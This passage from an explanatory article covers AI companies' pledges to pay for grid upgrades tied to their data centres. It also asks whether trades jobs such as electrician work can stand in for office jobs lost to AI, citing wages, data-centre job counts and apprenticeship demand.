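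The companies have also made promises about electricity bills. In January 2026, OpenAI said it would pay for the energy infrastructure that its Stargate sites need. Microsoft had already made a similar commitment, but many details of both plans were unclear, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says It Will Pay for Energy Upgrades at Stargate Sites* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic to shoulder some costs* (2026) reported that Anthropic promised in February to pay higher monthly charges to cover the full cost of the grid upgrades that connect its data centres. Google has backed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge and put $15 million towards lowering household bills in Virginia.

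So training isn't the companies' only answer, but Google presents the two together, as in its post on the pledge. More electricians could help a little with bills by speeding up the construction of power plants and substations, but who pays for that equipment depends on regulators and on the contracts between utilities and data centre owners.

### Are trades jobs a consolation for lost office jobs?

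Stan points out that Google sells AI that helps automate office work while it encourages people to become electricians and technicians, whose jobs AI can't yet do. Some executives promote the trades on the same grounds. Mary Barra, the head of General Motors, told Fortune that the trades may be "a little more AI-proof" than other careers and that a technician could earn $80,000 to $90,000, as Fore reported. The alliance Google helped found aims its message partly at adults who want to change careers.

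That is good advice for some people, but an office worker who started with Local 26 would earn about $54,000 for 2,000 hours of work a year, and starting pay at some other centres is closer to $35,000. Someone with a mortgage may not be able to accept that, and better pay comes only after several years.

Data centres create few permanent jobs for the size of the investment. Anthropic's $50 billion building plan would create about 800 permanent jobs and 2,400 construction jobs (O'Brien, 2025, *Anthropic says new $50B investment in data centers will create about 800*). The wider electrical trade is much larger, but it can't quickly take everyone who wants to join. Applications for commercial electrical apprenticeships rose by more than 70% between 2022 and 2024, according to Tolomia, while electrical apprenticeship starts rose by only 5% in 2024. Meta's earlier course for fibre technicians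 drew 35,000 applications in its first week, seven times the number of people Meta expects to train in its new academy's first intake.
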